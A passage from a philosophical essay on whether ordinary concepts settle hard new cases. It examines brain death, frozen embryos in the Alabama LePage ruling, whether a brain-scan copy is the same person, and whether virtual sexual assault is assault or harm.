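One could object that a definition may yet succeed, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people may fail to define a concept simply because the definition is hard to find. That is a fair warning, but it gives us no reason to think that any particular criterion was correct in 1954. A more serious problem is that Chiong relies on our agreeing about the vegetative patient. Philosophers who support the higher-brain criterion have considered her case carefully and think that she is dead, or that the person she was has died.

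### One death or several?

Rubenstein (2009), writing about the President's Council, rejects the idea that there could be no answer. "Death accepts no modifiers," he says, and the only question is whether it has happened. This fits ordinary speech, since we do not say that a grandmother is partly dead or less dead than her husband. We probably avoid saying this because we think of death as the end of someone's existence, and it is hard to imagine half existing. But even if every death is all or nothing, that does not mean we had already settled what has to end. The body of the boy with meningitis existed for twenty years after his brain was destroyed, and we would still have to decide whether the boy was that body.

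Nair-Collins (2018), in *A Biological Theory of Death*, proposes that death is the point at which the body can no longer restore its internal balance and disintegration takes over. Every cell lives in fluid whose salts, acidity, oxygen and sugar must stay within narrow limits, and the kidneys, lungs, liver, bones and many other parts help keep them there. This capacity shrinks with age, which is why old people recover less easily from a fall. Although the decline is gradual, he counts death as an event because it happens at a threshold, much as a nerve cell fires once its voltage reaches a certain level. Brain-dead patients on ventilators maintain the balance, so he concludes that they are "unequivocally alive".

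Nair-Collins defends the theory as science and does not claim to have analysed what people meant by death. He argues that it is simple, fits with the rest of physiology and was not designed to produce a convenient answer about organ donors. He is right that the rival theories look contrived by comparison. On some accounts of natural kinds, these merits would be enough to show that "death" had referred to the loss of homeostasis all along. But he says that his theory implies nothing about persons, and he recommends that public policy allow for several concepts of a person.

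The philosopher John Lizza asks us to imagine that doctors remove a man's head and keep his body going by machine. The headless body would be as integrated as a brain-dead one. The doctors then attach the head to another body and he wakes up, as monkeys did in experiments by the surgeon Robert White. Nobody has died, even if someone then destroys the original headless body. Lizza concludes that a body's organised functioning is not sufficient for a human being to be alive, and so a brain-dead patient is dead (*In Defense of Brain Death*, 2018).

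The thought experiment is persuasive about where the man is after the operation, but it applies less clearly to a patient who has no head elsewhere. The headless body may seem dispensable only because the man is still alive without it. Lizza accepts that something biological is alive in the brain-dead patient, and Nair-Collins accepts that a person may be gone. They agree about the patient's kidneys, brain and prospects. They disagree about whether the law should define death as the end of the organism or the end of the person, and no examination of the patient could settle that.

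Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody suggested in 1993 that the law need not draw a single line between life and death. Brody later described death as a "fuzzy set". An organism cannot fully belong to both the living and the dead, but for a while it may not fully belong to either. Halevy and Brody proposed that different acts become permissible at different stages. For example, surgeons could take organs once a patient had permanently lost consciousness and the ability to breathe, but an undertaker would have to wait for the heart to stop.

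This proposal resembles Chiong's view but abandons the single line he wants to keep. Critics fear it would cause confusion in families and hospitals, which is a reasonable worry if every line is called "death". The proposal is easier to accept if we keep that word for one stage and say what people may do at the others.

Halevy and Brody's comparison with a gradual process is misleading in one way. Ordinary dying has always been gradual, like the change from day to night, and the ordinary concept of death was vague about the exact moment, but this rarely caused trouble because the process was soon over. The boy with meningitis spent twenty years in a condition that combined signs of life and death in a way that no ordinary death does. He was not partway through ordinary dying, so more precise timing could not have settled whether he was dead.

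### What the public thinks

If nearly everyone had recognised brain death as death without being taught to, that would have been some evidence that the question had an answer before doctors decided it. No survey from before 1968 seems to have tested this, and respondents to later surveys had lived with the doctors' rule for decades.

Laura Siminoff, Christopher Burant and Stuart Youngner surveyed 1,351 Ohio residents for a study published in 2004. Over 98 per cent had heard of brain death, but only about a third believed a brain-dead person was legally dead. When the researchers described individual patients, 86 per cent called the brain-dead patient dead, but 57 per cent also said this of a patient in a coma, and 34 per cent of one in a vegetative state.

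The last figure is awkward for Chiong, who treats the vegetative patient as plainly alive. Few people would bury someone who was still breathing, so some respondents may have meant that her life was over in every way that mattered to them. But a supporter of the higher-brain criterion would begin to explain the figure in the same way. The 86 per cent for the brain-dead patient is no more reliable, because so many people gave the same answer about a patient in a coma.

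Newspapers add to the confusion. In 2005 the New York Times reported that doctors had declared a woman brain-dead, that her family had her respirator disconnected the next morning, and that she "died almost immediately". The reporter evidently thought she was still alive after the declaration.

Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025), in *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, tried to rule out ignorance as an explanation. They showed a two-minute film about brain death to 1,386 people in 49 American states and then tested them on it. The average score was 88 per cent. Yet 41.9 per cent agreed that a hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejected brain death. Only 24.4 per cent would ask for further treatment for themselves, and 27.3 per cent for a relative. So at least one respondent in six would require hospitals to provide treatment on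 request that they would not request for themselves. Many of them presumably wanted to respect the family's beliefs without sharing them, so the 41.9 per cent figure does not measure how many thought the patient was alive.

*An Investigation into U.S. Muslim Attitudes Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, a 2026 survey of 1,045 adults, asked separately about the law and personal belief. After watching a similar film, 72 per cent of respondents correctly identified the legal status of a brain-dead patient, while 41 per cent considered the patient alive by their own beliefs. Some evidently understood the legal rule and rejected it. The survey sampled only Muslims, so the results may not apply to Americans in general.

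### The rules in America and Britain

Every American state has a statute on brain death, according to NEJM Clinician. These statutes are usually modeled on the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which the President's Commission proposed in 1981. Under the Act, people are dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Bernat and colleagues objected from the start that the Act sets out two independent standards without explaining how they are related.

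Medical practice no longer quite matches the Act. In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology and other organisations told doctors to look for the *permanent* loss of function of *the brain as a whole*. A patient whose hypothalamus still regulates hormones can meet that standard, although not every function of her brain has stopped. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) describes the state laws as measuring the loss of all brain function "required for integrated functioning", but those words are not in the Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, tried to revise the Act but suspended the work in 2023 because the drafters could not agree.

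New Jersey allows people to reject brain death on religious grounds, in which case doctors must wait for their circulation and breathing to stop before declaring them dead. NEJM Clinician reports that hospitals outside New Jersey have no legal duty to keep supporting a patient's organs after declaring her dead. Japan applies the circulatory-respiratory standard by default, but people can choose the neurological one if they want to donate organs.

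Britain has no statute that defines death. The medical royal colleges described the diagnosis of brainstem death in 1976 and equated it with death in 1979, and the courts have followed them. In 1993 the House of Lords treated Tony Bland, a vegetative patient whose brainstem still worked, as alive, though it let his doctors stop feeding him. Under the colleges' current code, which took effect on 1 January 2025, death is always defined by what happens to the brain. A stopped heart counts because, without circulation, the brain permanently stops working. Bernat and colleagues had wanted a single brain-based standard for America too, but theirs required the loss of every brain function.

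### Jahi McMath and Adriana Smith

In December 2013 Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old girl, suffered severe brain damage after throat surgery in Oakland. Doctors declared her dead under California law. Her family did not believe them and moved her to New Jersey, where the law allowed her to remain on a ventilator as a living patient. Doctors there declared her dead in June 2018, after her circulation failed, so she has two recorded dates of death.

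Shewmon examined McMath and studied many videos of her. *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* reports his opinion that, by the end, she no longer met the criteria for brain death and was minimally conscious. If he was right, her loss of function had not been irreversible and she was alive on all four criteria, so the concept of death was not the problem. If he was wrong, her case was like that of the boy with meningitis, and two states classified the same condition differently.

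Most families in her position do not get that choice. When a seventeen-year-old girl was declared brain-dead in Indianapolis in 2022, her mother objected because of her beliefs, and a court ordered the hospital to stop all treatment. Brummett, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, told Kusterbeck that some hospitals keep the ventilator on for a time and then turn it off, while others transfer the patient to another facility. Most transferred patients go into cardiac arrest within a year, but a few remain in the same condition for years.

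Adriana Smith's family faced nearly the opposite problem. Smith, a nurse in Georgia, was about nine weeks pregnant when doctors declared her brain-dead in February 2025. Georgia bans most abortions once doctors can detect cardiac activity in the embryo, usually at about six weeks. Smith's mother said the hospital had told the family that the law required it to keep Smith's body functioning for the sake of the pregnancy. She said the decision should have been the family's. The state's attorney general said the law did not require this. In June doctors delivered a boy who weighed less than two pounds, and a few days later they turned off the ventilator.

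For nearly four months, Smith's body had nourished a growing fetus, which is one of the functions that Shewmon cites as evidence of life. Yet her legal status was not in dispute. Unlike McMath's family and doctors, Smith's agreed that she was dead, and the argument was over whether Georgia law allowed her family to have the ventilator stopped. In November 2025 the American Academy of Neurology published *Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Guidance on Communication, Objections, Pregnancy* (Lewis, Russell and colleagues, 2025), which covers both pregnant patients and families who object.

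## Are a frozen embryo and a digital copy covered by the concept of a person?

Adriana Smith's pregnancy was inside a woman's body, as lawmakers had always assumed a pregnancy would be. But an embryo in a fertility clinic can spend decades in a freezer, and people disagree about whether it is a child, or a person at all. A digital copy raises a different question. Suppose somebody scanned an adult's brain and ran a copy of it on a computer, and the copy thought and felt and was plainly a person. We would still have to ask whether it was the *same* person who was scanned. The two questions are easy to confuse because both use the word "person", but they are separate, just as a man who claims to be a missing heir is certainly a person whether or not he is the heir.

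### The embryos in Mobile

In December 2020, a patient at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, wandered through an unsecured door into a fertility clinic in the same building and took several frozen embryos out of storage. The embryos were so cold that they burned the patient's hand, and the patient dropped them. Three couples who had created the embryos through IVF sued the clinic and the hospital's owner under the 1872 Wrongful Death of a Minor Act. The Act lets parents claim punitive damages for the death of a "minor child", but does not define the phrase.

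The couples also sued for negligence, in case the courts decided that the embryos were property. The trial court dismissed both claims. It held that the embryos were not children, so there was no wrongful death. Yet it treated them as human lives when it rejected the negligence claim, holding that the couples could not recover the embryos' value because Alabama does not allow compensation for the loss of human life.

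In *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024), seven of the nine justices of the Supreme Court of Alabama voted to revive the wrongful-death claims. According to the Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024), no American court had previously treated frozen embryos outside the body as children under a wrongful-death statute.

Nobody in the case denied that an embryo is a living human being, or that the Act protects an unborn child in the womb, so Justice Jay Mitchell, who wrote the main opinion, thought the only question was whether the Act had an unwritten exception for unborn children outside the womb. He found none. A modern dictionary defines a child as "an unborn or recently born person", and Webster's 1864 dictionary defined it as "the immediate progeny of parents" and included the phrase "with child". The court had already ruled in 2012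 that parents could sue over the death of "any unborn child". Mitchell added that if the word were ambiguous, a 2018 amendment to the state constitution that supports the rights of unborn children would resolve the ambiguity.

Mitchell also relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, who wrote of the unborn as infants with a right to life. But Chief Justice Tom Parker, who agreed with Mitchell, quoted more of the passage in a footnote, including Blackstone's view that in law life begins when the infant can stir in the womb. That happens months into a pregnancy, while the embryos in Mobile were a few days old.

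Justice Greg Cook dissented. He asked how a reasonable reader would have understood "minor child" in 1872, when the common law did not regard an unborn infant as someone who could be killed. According to the rest of Webster's entry, people apply the term "to infants from their birth". The legislature extended the criminal law to the unborn in 2006, after a woman lost her son when she was eight and a half months pregnant, but the new definition of a person included only "an unborn child in utero". The court's later wrongful-death rulings had borrowed that definition. Mitchell answered that the definition set a minimum for civil cases, not a limit. Cook also accused the majority of assuming its conclusion by calling the embryos "extrauterine children" from the start.

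Cook is right about that last point. A rule needs an exception only for things it already covers, and whether the Act covered frozen embryos was the question before the court. But he weakens his appeal to 1872 by accepting the later rulings that protect a fetus in the womb. If he is right about the original meaning, the court had revised it long before the embryos were dropped in Mobile.

Justice Brady Mendheim voted with the majority but did not think the answer was clear. IVF was impossible in 1872 and for a century afterwards, and throughout that time "unborn child" had meant a child in its mother's womb. He still thought the court could read the Act to include frozen embryos, because the court, not the legislature, had always decided how far the Act reached. His opinion comes closest to Hart's view that a judge in such a case has to choose. The table is based on his account of the earlier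 rulings.

| Year | Could parents or the child's representative sue? |
|---|---|
| 1926 | Not for an injury before birth |
| 1972 | Yes, if the fetus could have survived outside the womb when injured, was born alive and later died |
| 1973 | Yes, even if the injury came before the fetus could have survived |
| 1974 | Yes, for a stillbirth at eight and a half months |
| 1993 | Not if the fetus died before it could have survived outside the womb |
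| 2011 | Yes, even if it died before that stage |
| 2024 | Yes, for an embryo in a freezer |

If the same accident had reached the court in 1995, the couples would almost certainly have lost, because an embryo a few days old cannot survive without a womb. The result depended on the order of events, as it did for the islanders and their aeroplane. This dependence is only weak evidence that the everyday concept of a child was open, because courts are supposed to follow precedent.

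### Is an embryo a person?

Mitchell said that the court did not need to decide the ethical status of the embryos. John Locke defined a person in the seventeenth century as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself the same thing at different times and places. An embryo is not a person by this definition, but neither is a newborn baby, so the definition does not capture what most people mean by "person". If a person is any living member of the human species, the baby is a person and the embryo probably is too. For most of history, people did not have to choose between these definitions, because nobody had an embryo in front of them to make a decision about.

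The second definition is hard to apply to identical twins. According to Mitchell, everyone involved in the case agreed that an unborn child is "a genetically unique human being whose life begins at fertilization". Identical twins are not genetically unique. They come from one embryo, which can split for up to about two weeks after fertilisation, so at least one twin did not exist as a separate individual at fertilisation. Twinning therefore makes fertilisation a less clear starting point than the justices supposed, though the embryo may still have been someone before it split, just as a flatworm is one animal until somebody cuts it in two.

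The couples had not consistently treated their embryos as children either. In their contracts with the clinic, the Fondes chose to have it destroy any embryo frozen for more than five years. The LePages chose to give theirs to researchers who would destroy them, and the Aysennes agreed that the clinic could experiment on abnormal embryos and discard them. No parent would agree to such terms for a two-year-old. People do not always think hard about the forms they sign, but these choices suggest that how the couples saw an embryo depended partly on whether they still hoped to have a child from it.

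Some people try to avoid the question of personhood. Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that we can say this about a fetus without deciding whether it is a person. His argument is harder to apply to a frozen embryo, which has no such future unless somebody thaws it and a woman agrees to carry it. In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), a divorce case, the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that frozen embryos were neither persons nor property but deserved special respect. This fits how many people feel, but it leaves open what respect requires when a couple disagree.

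### What the legislature did

The Alabama Legislature's *SB159* (2024) had its first reading eleven days after the ruling and took effect on 6 March. The Alabama Code's *Civil and criminal immunity regarding in vitro fertilization; individuals or entities* (2024) now protects people and companies providing or receiving IVF services from lawsuits and prosecution for "damage to or death of an embryo". According to its title, the bill also gives manufacturers of IVF supplies immunity from prosecution and a set way of calculating damages. The immunity applies to past events unless they were already in litigation when the law took effect, so it did not end the lawsuits that had prompted it.

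The new section does not define "child" or "person". The legislators used both "damage", a word for property, and "death", a word for living things, and so avoided deciding which an embryo is. The immunity leaves the court's reading of the 1872 Act in place. A frozen embryo in Alabama is therefore still a minor child under the Act, but its parents cannot sue the clinic that destroys it. They could apparently still sue a stranger who destroyed it, since he would be neither providing nor receiving IVF.

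The Supreme Court of Alabama refused to rehear the case in May 2024. Justice Will Sellers, who had dissented on the wrongful-death claims, wrote that the ruling had come as "a surprise, if not a shock" to citizens, many of whom had no reason to expect that it would delay a routine medical procedure. This surprise is only weak evidence that the word "child" did not already plainly cover frozen embryos, because Sellers was writing about the effect on patients, and people can understand the words of a rule and still be surprised by its consequences.

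The justices also argued about a hypothetical the couples had raised, a toddler who was conceived through IVF and grew to full term in an artificial womb. She would never have been in a woman's uterus, so on the clinic's reading she might not count as a child. Mendheim objected that the technology did not exist and that nobody wanted to deny such a child protection, while Cook said that courts decide cases on the facts before them. The example shows that a toddler does not need to have been in a womb to be a child, but it does not show that an embryo a few days old is a child.

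### One scan and several claimants

Philosophers who write about personal identity rely much more heavily on imaginary cases. Suppose a woman, Clara, lies down at noon on Monday in a scanner that records every relevant detail of her brain. A computer uses the recording to run a copy, which wakes in a simulated room and remembers everything up to noon. Nobody can do this. The complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain that a research consortium published in 2024 covers about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. People also disagree about whether such a program would be conscious, and if it were not, there would be no one in the simulation who could be Clara.

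In the simplest version, the scan destroys Clara's brain and body. The copy remembers her wedding, misses her children and wants to finish a letter she began that morning. Nobody else claims to be Clara, and one might be inclined to say that she has survived by unusual means.

Suppose the scan is harmless, and Clara gets up and goes to lunch while the copy wakes. Most of us would say that the woman at lunch is Clara and the copy is someone else. Yet the copy is exactly as it was in the first version and came from her brain in the same way. The only difference is what happened to the body in the scanner. In the 1950s, Bernard Williams used cases of duplication to argue that memory could not be enough for identity. Many philosophers have since found it odd that my survival could depend on what happens to someone else.

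In a third version, adapted from Derek Parfit, the scanner damages Clara's heart, and she will die on Thursday. She can talk to her copy until then. It may comfort her that someone will finish the letter, but she will probably still fear dying.

Finally, suppose the scan destroys Clara and the computer runs two copies, A and B. Identity is transitive, so if A is Clara and Clara is B, then A is B.

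If A = Clara and B = Clara, then A = B.

But on Tuesday A might start learning Portuguese while B does not. There is no reason to prefer A's claim to B's. So either neither is Clara, or one person is in two places at once, or the concept does not settle the matter. The table shows which features each claimant has and includes two familiar cases for comparison.

| Claimant | Clara's body | Clara's memories | Unbroken physical life | No rival |
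|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara after a night's sleep | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clara with severe amnesia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The only copy, Clara destroyed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clara at lunch while the copy runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The copy while Clara is at lunch | No | Yes | No | No |
| Each of two copies, Clara destroyed | No | Yes | No | No |

People have always lost memories to amnesia and dementia, and their families usually go on treating the body as the person. Nobody has ever had to deal with memories that left the body, or with a second claimant who truly remembered being the same person.

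### Can the question be empty?

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some questions about identity are empty, meaning that we can know everything that happened and still be unable to answer them, because the possible answers are only different descriptions of the same events. In his example, a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had no rule about whether it could be revived, we may be unable to say whether this is the old club or a new one exactly like it, even though there is nothing more to discover about the clubs.

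Parfit thought that people are like clubs in this respect. A person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences, and once we have described those, there is nothing more to find out. If we know that Clara's body is gone and the copy has her memories, we would learn nothing further from an answer to "Did Clara survive?" But he did not think that every such question was empty. When he imagined talking to a "Replica" of himself on Mars, he thought the Replica was clearly someone else.

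On an account like Field's of "mass", "the same person" might partially denote both the continuation of a body and the continuation of memory and character. "Clara survived" is then true on one reading and false on the other, so it is neither true nor false. The copying case differs from another of Parfit's, in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's. That case is about vagueness, because the question is how many cells are too many, whereas setting a number of cells would not settle whether Clara's only copy is Clara.

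Parfit also concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity. On that view, Clara should regard being copied and destroyed as about as good as continuing to live. But this does not follow from there being no hidden fact about whether the copy is her. She could accept that and still care a great deal about keeping her body.

Animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism, gives a definite answer. *Personal Identity and the Self* (Madden, 2024) introduces it as a hypothesis about what our thoughts about ourselves refer to. If animalism is right, Clara is either the woman at lunch or dead, and no recording of her brain could be her. The view is simple, and it explains why we don't think an amnesiac has been replaced. But if surgeons moved Clara's brain into another body, most people would say she went with it, although the organism seems to have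 stayed behind. Madden also discusses two kinds of real cases that are difficult for animalism, conjoined twins and patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. Animalism also has the problems about organisms that came up with brain death.

Animalism leaves the status of the frozen embryo open. An animalist can say that Clara was once an embryo without saying that the embryo was already a person, just as she was once a baby without being a taxpayer. Some philosophers who hold that we are organisms would even deny that she was ever a days-old embryo, because an embryo that can still become twins is not yet a single human organism.

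Roderick Chisholm and Richard Swinburne rejected the idea of an empty question more firmly. They thought that identity is a further fact, beyond facts about bodies and memories, and that it is always determinate. Suppose Clara learns that someone will torture copy A and reward copy B. She will want to know whether she is going to feel the pain, and it seems impossible to tell her that there is no answer. That is the strongest point in favour of the further fact. However, both copies would insist that they were Clara, and no test could show that either was wrong. We would also expect people who had only ever had one future to want an answer, even if there were none.

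### Should we trust imaginary cases?

Kathleen Wilkes argued in *Real People* (1988) that we learn little about our concept of a person from stories like Clara's. A useful experiment, even an imaginary one, changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. If people could copy themselves, marriage, property and punishment would all be different, and we have no idea what people in such a world would say. She preferred to study real patients, such as those with divided brains. Mark Johnston argued in "Human Beings" (1987) that we easily recognise one another every day without applying criteria of identity, so our reactions to bizarre stories may not express our grasp of the concept. They may come from a picture of the self as something that could detach from any body, which we have no good reason to accept.

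Two stories that Williams published in 1970 support their suspicion. In one, two people seem to exchange bodies, and readers usually think that each person goes where their memories go. In the other, you learn that someone will torture you tomorrow, but will first wipe your memory and give you somebody else's. You would probably still be afraid, which suggests that you expect to stay with your body. Yet what happens to you in the second story is the same as what happens to one of the people in the first.

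The real case that opens Shoemaker and Tobia's *Personal Identity* is less informative about duplication than it seems. Phineas Gage was a railway foreman who survived an 1848 explosion that drove an iron rod through his brain. He had been quiet and hard-working, but afterwards he seemed so different that his friends called him "no longer Gage". They were describing a change of character, not claiming that he had died and a stranger had taken his place. *One—But Not the Same* points out that when we tell a man's whole life using "he" throughout, we already treat him as one individual, even if we add that he was not the same person by the end.

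Parfit had a partial answer to critics like Wilkes. He said he was looking for "the criteria of personal identity that we actually use", and a story can help reveal these even if it could never come true. But whether other people react to the stories as he did is then an empirical question.

*Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (Weaver and Turri, 2018) reports six experiments on whether people think one person can continue as two, with 656 Americans recruited online. In the first, a man called Derek uses a teletransporter on Earth, after which his house there is empty. Half the participants read that a figure stepped out on Venus, where Derek's wife hugged him. The other half also read that another figure stepped out on Mars at the same moment, where Derek's mother hugged him. In this second group, 70 per cent said that Derek had hugged both women. Asked where he was, 56 per cent of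 them ticked both planets, compared with one person out of fifty in the first group.

The later experiments tried to rule out other explanations. The table gives the results for participants who read about two Dereks.

| Experiment | What the story changed | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two figures leave teletransporters | 70% | 56% |
| 2 | Each half of his brain goes into a new body | 73% | 51% |
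| 3 | He collects clothes or his infant children, and nobody greets him | 78% | 81% |
| 4 | He stays for a second, an hour or a week | 80% | 77% |
| 5 | He gains weight in both places, or gains in one and loses in the other | 77% | 88% |
| 6 | A shorter story that states the times | 70% | 79% |

The brain transplant case was the least clear. Average agreement that the wife and mother had hugged the same person was 3.82 on a six-point scale, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5. In the sixth experiment, by contrast, 88 per cent agreed to some extent that the same person had collected both garments.

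These answers need not be illogical, because most participants accepted what transitivity requires, that the man on Venus and the man on Mars are one man. They gave up the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time. They could even say that Derek was five pounds heavier on Venus and five pounds lighter on Mars, as a river can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. Weaver and Turri connect this with earlier studies in which adults said much the same about a duplicated animal and a split iceberg, and in which children of five and six gave similar answers. If they are right, the ordinary concept of a person never required being in only one place at a time, and nobody had noticed because this had always been true of people.

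I would not put that much weight on the results, though. The first question had no option for saying there was no answer. Someone might also agree that both men are Derek in the way that two copies of a novel can both be *Emma*. In the fourth experiment, both figures step back into the teletransporter at the end, which makes the story more like one of Parfit's own, in which he divides his mind in two to work on an exam question and then reunites it. He was happy to call that one person. There is no story in which the original stays behind and talks to his replica, which was the case Parfit was most confident about, and none involves a copy on a computer.

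Experiments of this kind have also made some philosophers more sceptical of thought experiments about personal identity, because people's judgments seem inconsistent from one story to the next. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports experiments meant to determine whether the inconsistency comes from a cognitive bias, which would make the judgments useless, or from a real difference between the cases, which would not.

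### A decided case and an imagined one

Wilkes's complaint that the background is missing does not apply to *LePage*. The justices knew what had happened in the clinic, how old the embryos were and what the couples had signed. They all accepted that the embryos were alive and human, but disagreed about whether the embryos were children under the Act. Some of that disagreement was about how judges should read old statutes, and would have remained even if the word had been perfectly clear. But learning more facts about embryos would not have ended the disagreement. In Clara's case, by contrast, we can always suspect that people disagree because they have filled in the story differently.

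The Alabama court also had to give an answer, because the couples had sued. A philosopher can call Clara's question empty and stop there, but a judge would have to rule if the copy claimed Clara's house. She could still decide who owned the house without deciding who the copy was, as the legislators decided about liability without saying what an embryo was.

Much might then depend on which dispute came first, because that ruling would give later courts a precedent. If a widower asked a court to recognise the only copy of his dead wife, Clara, and her children supported him, the judge might well call the copy Clara. If a copy emptied the bank account of a woman who was still alive, another judge would probably call it an impostor.

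## Do harm and community mean the same thing online?

People who meet online are clearly persons, but they are not physically together. For most of history, an attacker had to be within reach of his victim, and most members of a community lived near one another. Letters and curses, which could reach people far away, were exceptions. Once people could meet online, they had to ask whether an assault must involve a body and whether members of a community must share a place.

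### An assault in text

LambdaMOO was a database on a Xerox research computer in Palo Alto that more than a thousand people used as a shared imaginary house. Players typed what their characters said and did, and everyone whose character was in the same room read the result. Julian Dibbell's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993) describes how, one Monday night in March, a New York University student playing a clown called Mr Bungle used a program that let him write actions for other people's characters. He wrote sentences in which two of them, legba and Starsinger, performed sexual acts against their will and injured themselves.

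The woman who played legba, a doctoral student in Seattle, later told Dibbell that she was in tears when she wrote her first public response. Yet part of that response complained about a lack of civility. Two days after the attack, she asked the administrators to delete Mr Bungle for "raping Starsinger and I". Many other players also called the attack rape, but few wanted to report the student who played Mr Bungle to his university or to see whether California's law on obscene phone calls applied. They thought he had committed an offence against LambdaMOO and that LambdaMOO should punish it.

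Thirty years later, British police investigated a similar case. According to PC Gamer's *UK police begin first-ever investigation into sexual assault in the metaverse*, a girl under 16 was wearing a virtual-reality headset when several strangers' avatars approached and began touching hers. She complained in 2023, and the press reported the inquiry in January 2024. The Week's *Rape in the metaverse* describes the incident as an alleged rape by several adult men. Nobody had touched the girl physically. Euronews (2024) reports that police sources compared her possible trauma to that of a rape victim, but that the authorities feared a prosecution would fail because the law defines sexual assault as physical touching. The sources were unnamed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how badly she was affected.

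| Feature | Ordinary sexual assault | LambdaMOO | Virtual reality, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person acts deliberately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The act is sexual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The victim does not consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone touches the victim's body | Yes | No | No |
| The victim sees it happen to "her" body | Usually | No, she reads it | Yes |
| Risk of injury, infection or pregnancy | Often | No | No |
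| The victim can leave at once | Rarely | Yes, but others go on reading | Yes, by removing the headset |
| Distress | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are more complicated than they look. The Fuller Project describes an earlier case in which male avatars mobbed the avatar of psychotherapist Nina Jane Patel. She could have taken off her headset, but she froze.

### Was it the same wrong?

After some months on LambdaMOO, Dibbell found himself reasoning that rape must be a crime against the mind, since it need not cause pain or injury. That would make it the same kind of wrong as virtual rape, though much more serious. He offered this to show how immersion had changed his thinking, not as an argument, and as an argument it fails. The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute imagined a man who rapes an unconscious woman without injuring her, and she never finds out. This is plainly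 rape, although it causes her no distress. The man wrongs her by using her body. The virtual rape on LambdaMOO caused distress, but it didn't involve using anyone's body.

In *Meta-Rape*, McGlynn and Rigotti (2024) propose that term to emphasise that the experience and its harms are real. The term includes attacks that the victim feels through haptic technology, such as a vest that presses on her chest when someone gropes her avatar. The law on touching is difficult to apply to these attacks. Under England's Sexual Offences Act 2003, touching includes touching "with anything else" as well as with the body, and "through anything". Parliament was presumably thinking of objects and clothes. Before such vests existed, nobody had to decide whether a man who makes one press on a woman in another city is touching her with it or only sending a signal to a machine that she chose to wear.

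Without haptics, the LambdaMOO players' own view seems the most plausible: Mr Bungle did something seriously wrong, but different from rape. Some players argued that his victims could have used a command to block his text from their screens, but everyone else in the room would still have read it. Part of the wrong was that he humiliated two people in front of their friends by forging their actions, which is closer to circulating obscene letters in someone's name than to anything the law calls rape.

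Mr Bungle's defence was that his actions had no consequences in his real life. People who play shooting games kill one another's characters and nobody calls it murder, but they have agreed to play a game in which that happens. Nobody in LambdaMOO's living room had agreed to what he did. This lack of consent answers the claim that his actions were only play, but it does not show that they were an assault, because people can do many things to us without our consent that are not assaults.

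Harm is a broader concept than assault, and older cases give a clearer answer about it. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told a woman as a joke that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. She was ill for weeks, and an English court made him pay damages. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords held that silent phone calls could cause "bodily harm" under an 1861 statute if they made the victim mentally ill. Lord Steyn wrote, "A thing said is also a thing done." Before computers existed, the court in *Wilkinson* had already recognized that someone can do harm from a distance with words.

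The evolved mechanism behind social pain responds to even less. In a 2004 study by the psychologists Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson, people played a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. They felt about as rejected when they knew that a computer controlled the other players as when they thought people did. A computer cannot shun anybody, so in Sperber's terms the game may fall within the mechanism's actual domain but not its proper domain. An online victim's distress is real and matters morally, but we cannot tell from it which wrong somebody has done her.

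### Concept creep

People who call the attack on LambdaMOO rape are using the word more widely than courts did in 1993. Haslam (2016) argued in *Concept Creep* that psychologists had widened many of their concepts of harm in recent decades. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept creeps *horizontally* when people extend it to new kinds of thing, and *vertically* when they extend it to milder cases.

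*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* gives bullying as an example. In the 1970s psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. They later extended it horizontally to adults at work, to shunning and to online intimidation. They also extended it vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened only once or involved a victim as powerful as the bully. The concept of abuse similarly came to include emotional abuse and neglect.

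This is good evidence that the experts' definitions widened, but weaker evidence that the ordinary meanings of the words did. People already used "bully" for adults in 1854, when Charles Dickens called the mill owner Josiah Bounderby "the Bully of humility" in *Hard Times*. When psychologists began to write about bullying at work, they were moving closer to ordinary English.

Vertical creep concerns vagueness, because it moves a line along a scale that people already know. Horizontal creep is more likely to involve open texture, but only if earlier speakers had not encountered the new kind of case. Online intimidation was new in this sense, but shunning was not.

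People disagree about whether the widening is good. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common accounts of the growing concern with harm. People are either noticing harms they used to tolerate, a view often associated with the left, or they have become oversensitive, a view often associated with the right. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, points out that the sides can also be reversed, as conservatives often apply "censorship" and "cancelling" more widely and progressives object.

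Kitsik also questions Haslam's claim that the meanings of the words have expanded. She says only that people now use a word to point out a problem in more kinds of cases, and that others accept this, which leaves open whether its meaning has changed. She discusses the philosopher Ishani Maitra's concern that when we group an experience with a familiar wrong, we make it easier to explain but hide what is different about it. Kitsik thinks the danger is small because speakers can always add a qualification, as in "virtual rape".

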